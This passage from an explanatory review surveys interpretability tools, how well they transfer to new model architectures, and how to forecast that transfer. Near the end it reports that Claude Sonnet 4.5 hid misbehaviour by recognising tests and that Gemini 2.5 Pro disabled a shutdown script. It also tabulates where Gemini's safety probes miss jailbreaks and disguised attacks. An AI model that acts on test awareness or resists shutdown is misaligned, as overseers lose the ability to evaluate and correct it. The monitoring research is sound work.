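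2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction v perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra photograph x, compute how fast the zebra score h changes as the activations f(x) move along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so more stripes would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

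Even a random set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each vector, typically 500 times, against different random photographs and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated "dotted", which had seemed important for zebras. The test checks whether the difference is consistent, not whether it is large, so with 500 runs even an average score of 0.52 could be significant. The score also counts only the sign of S(x), so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph still scores 1.

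To check TCAV against a known answer, the team wrote captions such as "cab" on training images and varied how often the captions were correct. They then tested each network on images without captions to see whether it had relied on the picture or the text. TCAV's scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who tried to answer the same question from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

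TCAV also helped explain an error made by a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that it gave weight to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. A doctor who saw this wanted to tell the model to rely less on these aneurysms.

### Steering vectors

TCAV calculates what a very small step along a direction would do. Steering takes a large step and lets the model continue. The usual steering vector is the difference in means that *AxBench* tested:

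v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, scaled the difference, and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. With the "love" vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

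Steering had a smaller effect on more practical goals. It reduced the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but made the text noticeably less fluent. On Llama 3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency.

Concept activation vectors and steering vectors both use contrasting examples to find a concept's direction, but steering does not seem to have developed from TCAV. Turner and colleagues trace it to image generators, in which adding a direction could make a face smile, and to arithmetic on word embeddings. Kim and colleagues also cite work on directions in image generators and word embeddings, so the two methods draw on some of the same earlier work. Another group independently developed a steering method to make language models more truthful. It uses probes to choose which attention heads to change.

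The difference in means and a linear classifier can give very different directions. Suppose a concept raises one coordinate by 4, where activations have a standard deviation of 4, and another by 1, where the standard deviation is 0.5. The difference in means is (4, 1). If the coordinates vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.25, 4). This direction lies almost entirely along the second coordinate because that one is less noisy. If the model mainly uses the first, adding the classifier's direction to the activations will do little.

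This may help explain why linear probes in *AxBench* detected concepts about as well as differences in means but steered much worse. Concept activation vectors also come from a classifier, so a low TCAV score may mean only that the network does not use the direction the classifier found.

Prompting was the best way to control a model's output in *AxBench*, but it made OPT's output more toxic in Turner and colleagues' tests, probably because OPT wasn't trained to follow instructions. Steering is therefore most useful when a prompt can't make the change, as with the Jacobian lens swaps of a model's intermediate steps.

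### Changing one rule in an image generator

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) permanently changed the weights of networks that generate photographs. They treated one layer's weight matrix W as an associative memory that takes a key k and returns a value v ≈ Wk. In a generator of church pictures, a key might represent the top of a tower and its value the shapes to draw there.

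To change a rule, they needed a new matrix that returns a chosen value v\* for the key k\* and changes the other stored pairs as little as possible. If the columns of K are the existing keys and those of V their values, the problem is to

minimize ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*.

The solution adds a matrix of rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

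C measures how heavily existing keys use each direction, so multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions they use less. In a small example, keys have two entries, values are single numbers, W is (2, 1), and C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. W currently maps the key k\* = (1, 1) to 3, and the goal is 8. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0.25), Λ is 5/1.25 = 4, and the new W is (2, 1) + 4(1, 0.25) = (6, 2), which maps k\* to 8. The second entry of W changes by only a quarter as much as the first because existing keys use that direction more heavily.

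The values for other keys can still change. The value for any key k shifts by Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), so it stays the same only if the overlap k\*ᵀC⁻¹k is zero. In the example, the key (0, 1) used to return 1 and now returns 2, while (1, −4) still returns −2.

The real layers included nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k\* and found Λ by optimization. A user copied an object, pasted it into one generated image and marked a few similar places. An edit to replace domes with spires changed 92% of dome pixels as intended, compared with 41% when the team fine-tuned all the weights. It also changed the rest of the picture far less than fine-tuning did.

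Another edit removed the imitation watermarks that the generator produced. The original model put 90 visible watermarks into 1,000 images, and the edited model produced none. Switching off the 30 neurons most related to the watermark text instead left 6 watermarks, and switching off 60 left 4 and distorted the buildings. However, when people compared images from the dome edit with the unedited versions, they judged the unedited version more realistic 64% of the time.

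### Changing one fact in GPT

Bau and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that people would want to rewrite models such as GPT-3 too. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) first applied the method to image classifiers, for instance to make a network treat wooden wheels as ordinary wheels. A year later, Meng, Bau and colleagues used ROME (rank-one model editing) to change facts in GPT-2 XL in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

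A user had pointed to the place to change in the generator, but in GPT the team looked for it with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and restored one internal activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers mattered much more than attention at that position, so the team proposed that the model's middle MLP layers store facts about the subject.

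ROME treats the second matrix of one such MLP as the associative memory. The key k\* is the average of the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" across 50 short random openings. Gradient descent finds the value v\*, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. The formula is the same as in the image generator, but it is easier to apply because no nonlinear step follows this matrix inside the MLP.

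On a standard set of 10,000 edits, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer produced it 99.6% of the time, but only 47.2% of the time when the question was reworded. On a harder set of false statements, Meng and colleagues report that ROME was the only method whose edits worked under new wordings without affecting other subjects.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

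*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit, although the edits had seemed to confirm the location that tracing found. Edits could work well in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. This is probably because every MLP adds its output to the same residual stream, so a strong enough vector for "Paris" can override "Seattle" from many different layers, whether or not the original fact was stored there.

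ROME therefore works as an editing tool, but its success is weak evidence about where GPT stores facts. Some later work skips causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, edits moral judgements by applying ROME to a default layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also applies ROME to a recurrent model.

Side effects are a bigger problem for people who want to use edited models. The formula protects the keys in C only on average, and a changed fact may have many consequences that the edit does not reach. For example, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris should also change the model's answer about which country it is in. The standard test is poor at detecting damage because it checks one unrelated fact per edit, and the unedited model already gets about three quarters of those wrong. Turner and colleagues list weight editing among methods with known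 side effects on a model's overall performance. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) uses a synthetic task to study how editing damages a model's internal representations.

### Probes on Gemini

Of these tools, probes have the clearest practical use in 2026. They need almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

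An ordinary linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, which works badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.5, but in one of 100,000 tokens it is about −1, the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected design instead takes a weighted average over every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result. The table compares both probes, trained only on shorter prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash asked directly to judge the prompt.

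| Test | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

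When a probe keeps the highest score, a longer prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. One probe that kept the highest-scoring single tokens caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The selected probe avoids this problem, but it still misses many attacks that unfold over several turns or are hidden in a story.

Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining the two methods. The probe classifies clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

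### New models and new data

Probes seem to transfer better to a new version of a model than to new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them to a reasoning model and a chat model derived from each. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. This is less surprising than it sounds, because two directions 35 degrees apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.82.

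On new prompts, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, which might include a question about how to kill a computer process. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not work on another, so users have to recalibrate the probes on their own data.

Probes for truth have a similar weakness. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to separate true from false medical statements in four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Moving to another medical specialty lowered the AUROC by only about 0.03, and a change in writing style lowered it by about 0.10. The AUROC fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of medical questions, and the format of the questions did not explain the drop. The probes had apparently learned something about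 their training dataset as well as about truth. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for probes that estimate how likely a model is to answer correctly. These probes work reasonably well on new datasets from the same field, but not consistently across fields, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

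## Later moves to recurrent, mixture-of-experts, diffusion and vision transformer models

Applying a probe to a different transformer is a much smaller step than moving from image classifiers to text. The step to several newer kinds of model is somewhere in between. Some language models have no attention, some use different parts of the network for different tokens, and some fill in a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers have also taken tools they refined on language models back to images, applying them to classifiers that are transformers.

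### Steering, lenses and probes on recurrent models

Instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention, a recurrent model carries a summary of fixed size, its state, and updates it at each token. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) takes the task about John and Mary to Mamba, a recurrent language model from 2023, and gives its update rule, which in simplified form is

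hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ
yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ the state and yₜ the output. A is always below 1, so old information fades. If A is 0.5 and B is 1, an input of 4 followed by two zeros gives states of 4, 2 and 1. Mamba computes A, B and C from its input, so it can hold the state nearly steady at some tokens and let it fade at others. Each layer adds its output to a residual stream, as in a transformer.

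Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer interpretability tools on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. For steering, they compared Mamba 2.8b with the transformer BTLM 3b, and RWKV-v5 7b with the transformer Llama-2-7b. The first comparison is better controlled because both models were trained on the same text and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat data.

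They made steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, from multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Steering changed the probability of the matching answer by at most 0.15 on Mamba, for survival instinct, and at most 0.2 on BTLM, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. These figures come from the best layer for each setting, so steering at a layer chosen in advance would probably have less effect. Steering affected RWKV less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently across layers.

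Recurrent models did not prove easier to steer through the residual stream, although the team had expected them to, since everything these models remember has to fit into the state. The team also steered the state itself, by adding the average difference between states instead of between activations. This worked on both recurrent models. Combining it with ordinary steering had a slightly larger effect, though less than the sum of the two, probably because a change to the residual stream already changes the state. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token of the reply, but in one demonstration the team added a "French minus English" vector to RWKV's state at a single token just before the reply, and the model told its story about a dog in French.

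The tuned lens transferred just as easily. On Mamba and RWKV-v4, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens did at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's early layers, both lenses did worse than on the other models and tended to return the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them, which is unrelated to recurrence.

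To test probes, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and right answers when it contained "Alice". They trained probes for the right answer on easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. Depending on the type of probe, the average AUROC was 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM. The main table lists 0.52 for one BTLM probe, but its task-by-task results average 0.71. Mamba's lead is weak evidence of a difference between the models. For logistic regression, nearly half of the lead comes from multiplication, one of the eleven tasks, and on two other arithmetic tasks the probes were at chance on both models.

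### Facts and circuits in Mamba

Paulo and colleagues did not study circuits. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* does so in part, comparing Mamba-2.8b with a Pythia transformer of the same size. For 400 facts, the researchers patched activations between prompts about different people, such as Michael Jordan and Pelé. As in GPT, the activations that mattered were in the early and middle layers at the last token of the name, and in later layers at the end of the prompt.

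Mamba's individual components matched a transformer's less closely. In a transformer, the MLPs matter at the subject's name and hardly at all at the end of the prompt, which is why Meng and colleagues chose to edit an MLP. No component of Mamba has that profile. Each Mamba block has three large matrices, one that feeds the recurrence, one that computes a gate, and one that writes the result to the residual stream. Rank-one edits to any of the three scored well over a range of early and middle layers. Edits to the output matrix did best. Edits to the gate failed abruptly at some middle layers, although the gate looked most like an MLP in the patching results. As with GPT, tracing was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

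Attention knockout only partly carries over to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can block the attention link between two tokens to test whether the model needs to pass information between them. Mamba has no such link to block, because a token's information goes through a convolution and a nonlinear function before it mixes into the state. Researchers could only replace a token's input to the recurrence with an average, which hides the token from all later tokens. The results resembled those for GPT, but they cannot show which later token needed the information.

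Some later work starts from parts that only Mamba has. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) groups Mamba's parameters by their effect on the output. It identifies two sets of bias weights that a search for counterparts to attention heads would have missed, and that seem to control how the model handles time.

### When a patch changes which experts run

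Mixture-of-experts models are still transformers, but a router picks which experts run on each token. A patch in one layer can change which experts run in a later one. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of running different experts.

Expert routing also breaks attribution patching's assumption that a gradient can predict the effect of a patch. Suppose a router scores expert A at 2.1 and expert B at 2.0 and runs only the higher-scoring one. A raises the right answer's score by 1, and B lowers it by 1. A patch in an earlier layer that lowers A's router score by 0.2 makes the model switch to B, and the right answer's score drops by 2. The gradient doesn't reflect this drop because it measures the effect of very small changes, which would have left A running.

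Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in practice in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*. They swapped experts in two or three layers of Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, which run 8 of 256 and 8 of 128 experts per layer, and measured how the model's preference between two answers changed. For each of 24 questions, they identified the 5 of 32 combinations of swaps that had the largest effects. Attribution patching found 54% of these on Qwen3.6 and 63% on Gemma4, compared with 16% expected from random picks. A more elaborate version, which uses second derivatives at five points along the path, found 63% and 78%.

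The team then repeated the swaps with all later choices of expert held fixed. On Qwen3.6, the error of the second-derivative method fell from 0.055 to 0.0002, while the effects were still 91% as large on average. Expert switching therefore caused almost all of the error. Using twenty points instead of five made almost no difference, because extra gradients between the jumps do not measure them.

Xu and colleagues added an estimate of the switches between experts, which raised the share found to 79% on Qwen3.6 and 83% on Gemma4, though the gain on Gemma4 is about the size of its margin of error. The method is meant to be a shortcut, but for now it takes more compute than running every swap. Freezing the choice of experts takes less compute, but the prediction then describes a model that cannot switch experts.

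### Diffusion language models have no single next token

A diffusion language model starts from a passage with many masked positions. At each step it predicts all of them, keeps some predictions and masks the rest again. Many tools for ordinary models measure behaviour by the score of the next token, for example by comparing "Mary" with "John" at the end of the prompt. In a diffusion model, "Mary" may appear at an early step while other words, such as "bag", are still masked. A researcher has to choose a step, a position and which other words should be visible, and each choice could change the result.

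*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* speculates that any model that reads from left to right will recall facts at the end of a name, where it can first identify the subject. Diffusion models would also be a good test of this idea, because they can use words on both sides.

SAEs do not depend on a next token, so they were easier to move to diffusion models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*DLM-Scope*, 2026) trained them on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary models of similar size. For the diffusion models, they had to decide whether to train on activations from masked or unmasked positions, and they trained a separate SAE on each. They also had to decide when to steer, since generation takes many steps. They added the feature's direction at all 30 steps, to every position in Dream and only to masked positions in LLaDA.

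Steering scores combined how strongly the concept appeared with how fluent the text was. In the deepest layer tested, the better Dream SAE scored 0.38 and the one for Qwen-2.5-7B scored −0.02. At layer 14, the Qwen SAE scored higher, with 0.14 against 0.11. Steering is also reapplied to Dream at every denoising step, so its higher scores may be due more to how it generates text than to the quality of its features.

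Researchers often replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and treat the resulting rise in prediction error as a measure of what the SAE lost. In Dream's early layers, the sparsest reconstructions lowered the error instead. The SAE had evidently changed the computation in a way that improved prediction, so a low error there doesn't show that it copied the activations faithfully.

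### Back to images

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Its neurons are harder to interpret than those of convolutional networks, and image synthesis had been hard to apply to it. Two tools from language models did better. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers: a standard classifier (ViT), CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels. They labelled 6,600 features by hand. In blind ratings, they and 16 people from outside the field found the features clearer than single neurons at every layer.

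Early features looked meaningless when people saw only the whole images that activated them most, but made sense once the display also marked the patch that activated them. One feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner falls inside a single patch. The second layer also contains curve detectors. The team tested them on curves at different angles, as Cammarata and colleagues had done on InceptionV1, and found that together they cover every orientation.

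Circuit tracing needed bigger changes. Language researchers usually trace circuits on short prompts, but an image has hundreds of patches, so Kim and colleagues linked features in neighbouring layers of the residual stream without analysing attention, and averaged over patches. They also traced links back only from features already in the circuit, and corrected for noisy gradients, a known problem in vision transformers. The table shows the percentage of the model's score for the right category that each circuit reproduced, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

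| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE features | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| SAE features, basic method | 65 | 59 | 51 |
| With links traced from chosen features | 74 | 64 | 52 |
| With corrected gradients as well | 94 | 85 | 82 |
| Neurons, with both changes | 61 | 43 | 32 |

Corrected gradients made the most difference, much as RelP's rules did on language models. The last row is less informative than it looks because its "neurons" appear to be entries of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues found to be competitive with SAEs. These circuits also leave out attention, so they can't show how information travels from one part of the image to another.

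### The same tool on many models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, published in late 2026, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues used the same recipe to build a refusal direction in each of 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction to the activations, 10 of the 11 models refused at least half of a set of harmless requests, while Mistral-7B refused only 20%. The recipe therefore transferred well, but it needed adjusting. The necessary strength varied eightfold, and in the largest Qwen model the direction worked only at a later layer than in the others.

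They then tested whether a direction found in one model works in another. To translate the direction, they fitted a linear map between the two models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts. They scored the translated direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own direction. For example, if the target model refuses 80% of harmless requests when steered with its own direction and 60% with the translated one, the score is 75%, assuming it refuses none without steering. Across 100 pairs of models, the average score was 54% with a map fitted on ordinary questions, 102% after they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and 2% with a map fitted only on school mathematics problems. Random directions scored at most 1%.

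A map can evidently transfer a distinction only if its training prompts contain that distinction. This may explain why, in an earlier study cited by Armstrong and colleagues, imported directions changed behaviour no more than random ones did. Transferring the refusal direction has little practical benefit, since anyone with those 32 labelled prompts could build it directly in the new model.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) move probes between models without fitting a map. They describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference texts. A probe trained on these angles can be used on any model, whatever its width or depth. Within their main groups of models, imported probes kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the target model,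 depending on the task. An ordinary probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have activations of the same size.

Results were more mixed on model families outside those groups. Probes for whether a trivia answer is correct worked as well as before. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, whereas probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, but it differs from the others in too many ways to attribute the low score to its experts. Neither study tests a monitor across one developer's successive releases, the case that matters most to someone maintaining one.

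### What the easy moves had in common

Steering, linear probes, the tuned lens and SAEs need little more than a vector at each position that every layer adds to. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all have one, and so do the ResNet image classifiers on which Alain and Bengio tested their probes. This shared feature is a design convention and could change. Paulo and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the tuned lens would suit even the original transformer, which normalized the vector after each addition.

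Tools that track information between positions depend on how an architecture moves that information, so attention knockout became less precise on Mamba. Gradient methods can be applied to almost any architecture, but researchers must measure their accuracy again for each one. Saturated attention, noisy gradients and expert switching each needed a different fix, and researchers could judge these fixes only because they had actual interventions to compare them with.

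## Using the record to forecast whether a tool will work on the next model

Anyone who relies on a probe or a lens to check one model will want to know whether it will work on the next. They can reason from the details of the tool and the new model, which psychologists call the inside view, or they can take the outside view and count how often similar transfers between models have succeeded. Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view, and its best-known users are planners of road and rail projects.

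### The three steps

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, tells forecasters to choose a class of similar past cases, work out the spread of their outcomes, and place the new case within that spread. The class must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its members are comparable.

The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Kahneman concedes in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's survey was informal, but even this rough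 count was far more accurate than the team's own estimates.

The last step adjusts the forecast for differences between the new case and the others. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) describes it as asking whether a project is more or less risky than the rest of its class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) lists the fixed adjustments that British transport planners use. A road planner who accepts a 50% risk of going over budget adds 15% to the estimate, and one who accepts only a 20% risk adds 32%. For railways, the adjustment at 50% risk is 40%. The forecast thus depends on how much risk the planner accepts and which class the project is placed in, and for interpretability tools people can dispute both.

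### Ten tools, scored

The table scores ten tools on four standards, from running on a language model to beating simpler methods at a real task. The median gap is seven years, but the gaps are upper limits because earlier tests of some tools, such as relevance propagation, probably exist.

| Tool | Images | Tested on text | Gap | Runs | Depends on learning | Predicts changes | Beats simpler methods |
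|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | 2021 | 8 | yes | yes | untested | no |
| Relevance propagation | 2015 | 2025 | 10 | yes | untested | yes | no |
| Top-activating examples | 2013 | 2021 | 8 | yes | no | untested | untested |
| Synthesized inputs | 2013 | 2024 | 11 | yes | untested | untested | untested |
| Neuron descriptions | 2017 | 2023 | 6 | yes | untested | yes | no |
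| Circuit analysis | 2020 | 2021 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | untested |
| Sparse dictionaries | 1996 | 2023 | 27 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Linear probes | 2016 | 2019 | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Concept directions | 2017 | 2023 | 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank-one edits | 2020 | 2022 | 2 | yes | untested | yes | untested |

Only evidence from language models counts. A tool depends on learning if its output gets clearly worse when researchers substitute random weights, labels or directions. It predicts changes if researchers altered a model's activations or weights and got the expected result more often than with a control. It beats simpler methods if it has at least once outperformed the best simple method tried, on a task that people outside the field want done. A criterion is marked "untested" if it hasn't been tested or has only been tested indirectly.

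Another scorer could reasonably change several entries. Neuron descriptions get a "no" for usefulness because simple trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better than neurons did. Saliency maps count as untested on predicting changes because researchers checked them by changing the input, not the model. Sparse dictionaries get a "no" for learning because their labels were about as good on large models with random weights as on trained ones, although other properties of their features did differ. Probes get a "yes" for learning because of control tasks, although these tasks don't change the model.

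The "yes" for the usefulness of concept directions is the most doubtful, since prompting easily beat them in the *AxBench* comparison. It depends on one audit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. With such results, it is hard to rule out that the vector itself caused some of the misbehaviour.

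### From counts to chances

If k of n past cases succeeded, a simple estimate for the next one is (k + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that every case has the same unknown chance p of success and that, beforehand, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The average value of p after seeing the cases is then

∫pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp / ∫pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = (k + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The effect is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or 92%, and not certainty.

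Six of the ten tools predict changes, which gives an estimate of 7/12, or 58%. Three of the other four are untested, and leaving them out gives 7/9, or 78%. With only ten cases, the 90% range around the 58% estimate is wide, running from 35% to 80% under the same assumptions.

The ten cases are also not independent. Saliency maps and relevance propagation both pass scores backward through the network. Top-activating examples, synthesized inputs and neuron descriptions are all ways to find out what a unit responds to, and probes and concept directions both find a direction from labelled examples. Treating each of these groups as one family, and each remaining case as its own, leaves six families. A family could count as a success if any member succeeds, or only if all do.

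| Standard | Ten tools, untested = failure | Tested tools only | Six families, any member | Six families, every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 92% | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Depends on learning | 42% | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| Predicts changes | 58% | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Beats simpler methods | 25% | 38% | 25% | 25% |

The estimate for predicting changes depends heavily on how one counts. The estimate for beating simpler methods stays low throughout, and falls further under a stricter definition of the class. That definition excludes probes, concept directions and sparse dictionaries, because they did not simply move to text from image classifiers. Of the seven remaining tools, four predict changes and none beats simpler methods. By the rule of succession, the estimates are 5/9 (56%) for predicting changes and 1/9 (11%) for beating simpler methods. The two tools that do beat simpler methods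 are therefore both among the three excluded, which owe little to image classifiers.

### Problems with the reference class

A tool that never ran on a language model would probably not be in the table, so the perfect score for running means little. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, two of the most popular methods for images, are missing because the studies behind the table did not try them on language models. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed attempts to use an image tool on language models. Nobody knows how many such failures went unpublished, but if there were five, the chance of predicting changes would fall from 58% to 41%, and the chance of beating simpler methods from 25% to 18%.

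A small group of people also made many of these moves from vision to language models. Olah, Bau and Cammarata, for example, each worked on tools for image models and then on their counterparts for text. Their successes may be due as much to skill and persistence as to the tools. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. A newcomer applying a published tool to a new model may do worse than the tool's inventors.

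Researchers also changed most of the successful tools to use them on language models. Circuit researchers switched from reading weights to altering activations, and relevance propagation needed new rules for normalization and gates. Of the six tools that predict changes, only rank-one editing kept its original formula. If only tools that worked unchanged count as successes, one in ten succeeded, and the estimated chance of success is 17%.

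Researchers keep revising a tool after releasing it. Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026, and by October Ayonrinde and Lindsey had a drop-in replacement. The swaps that supported the original lens did not test its successor, so someone who updates the software and cites the July results is relying on evidence about a different tool.

These problems all suggest that the estimates are too high. But the estimates could instead be too low, because a new release from the same company usually resembles its predecessor far more than a language model resembles an image classifier. A closer reference class might be uses of the recipe for finding a refusal direction, which worked on 10 of 11 chat models and gives an estimate of 11/13, or 85%. But that class covers only one recipe and one behaviour, so it may be too narrow for anyone who wants to detect lying.

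Newer models can also recognize when they are being tested, which image classifiers cannot do. Older tests can therefore still run but give misleadingly clean results, as they did in the audit of Sonnet 4.5. Flyvbjerg (2006) concedes that reference classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could be such an outcome.

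### The laboratories' forecasts and changes of course

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that a dependable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

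Amodei argued mainly from recent progress on features and circuits, much as the curriculum team argued from its own plans. The table gives little support to the 2027 goal. Only two of the ten tools have beaten a simple method at even one job, which is far easier than reliably detecting most problems. With 2027 a few weeks away, published results are still a long way from the goal. The record of ten tools, most of which moved to language models between 2019 and 2025, can't settle the longer forecast.

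In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had given up aiming for complete reverse-engineering, partly because they were disappointed with progress, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how well they reconstructed activations. In hindsight, they learned little from this about whether the features were useful. They now test methods on tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal, and they start with the simplest method available.

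In one case, the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, was enough, and no tool for reading activations was needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read its reasoning and guessed that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

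Nanda was blunter with Wiblin, who reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In the comments on the DeepMind post, a long-standing critic thanked Nanda and added, "Most people pivot quietly." If that is true, the public record makes the field's bets look better than they were. Another commenter objected to the new approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories and that work judged by near-term goals may miss such discoveries. This is a fair argument for funding some open-ended research, but it doesn't help anyone choosing a monitoring tool this year.

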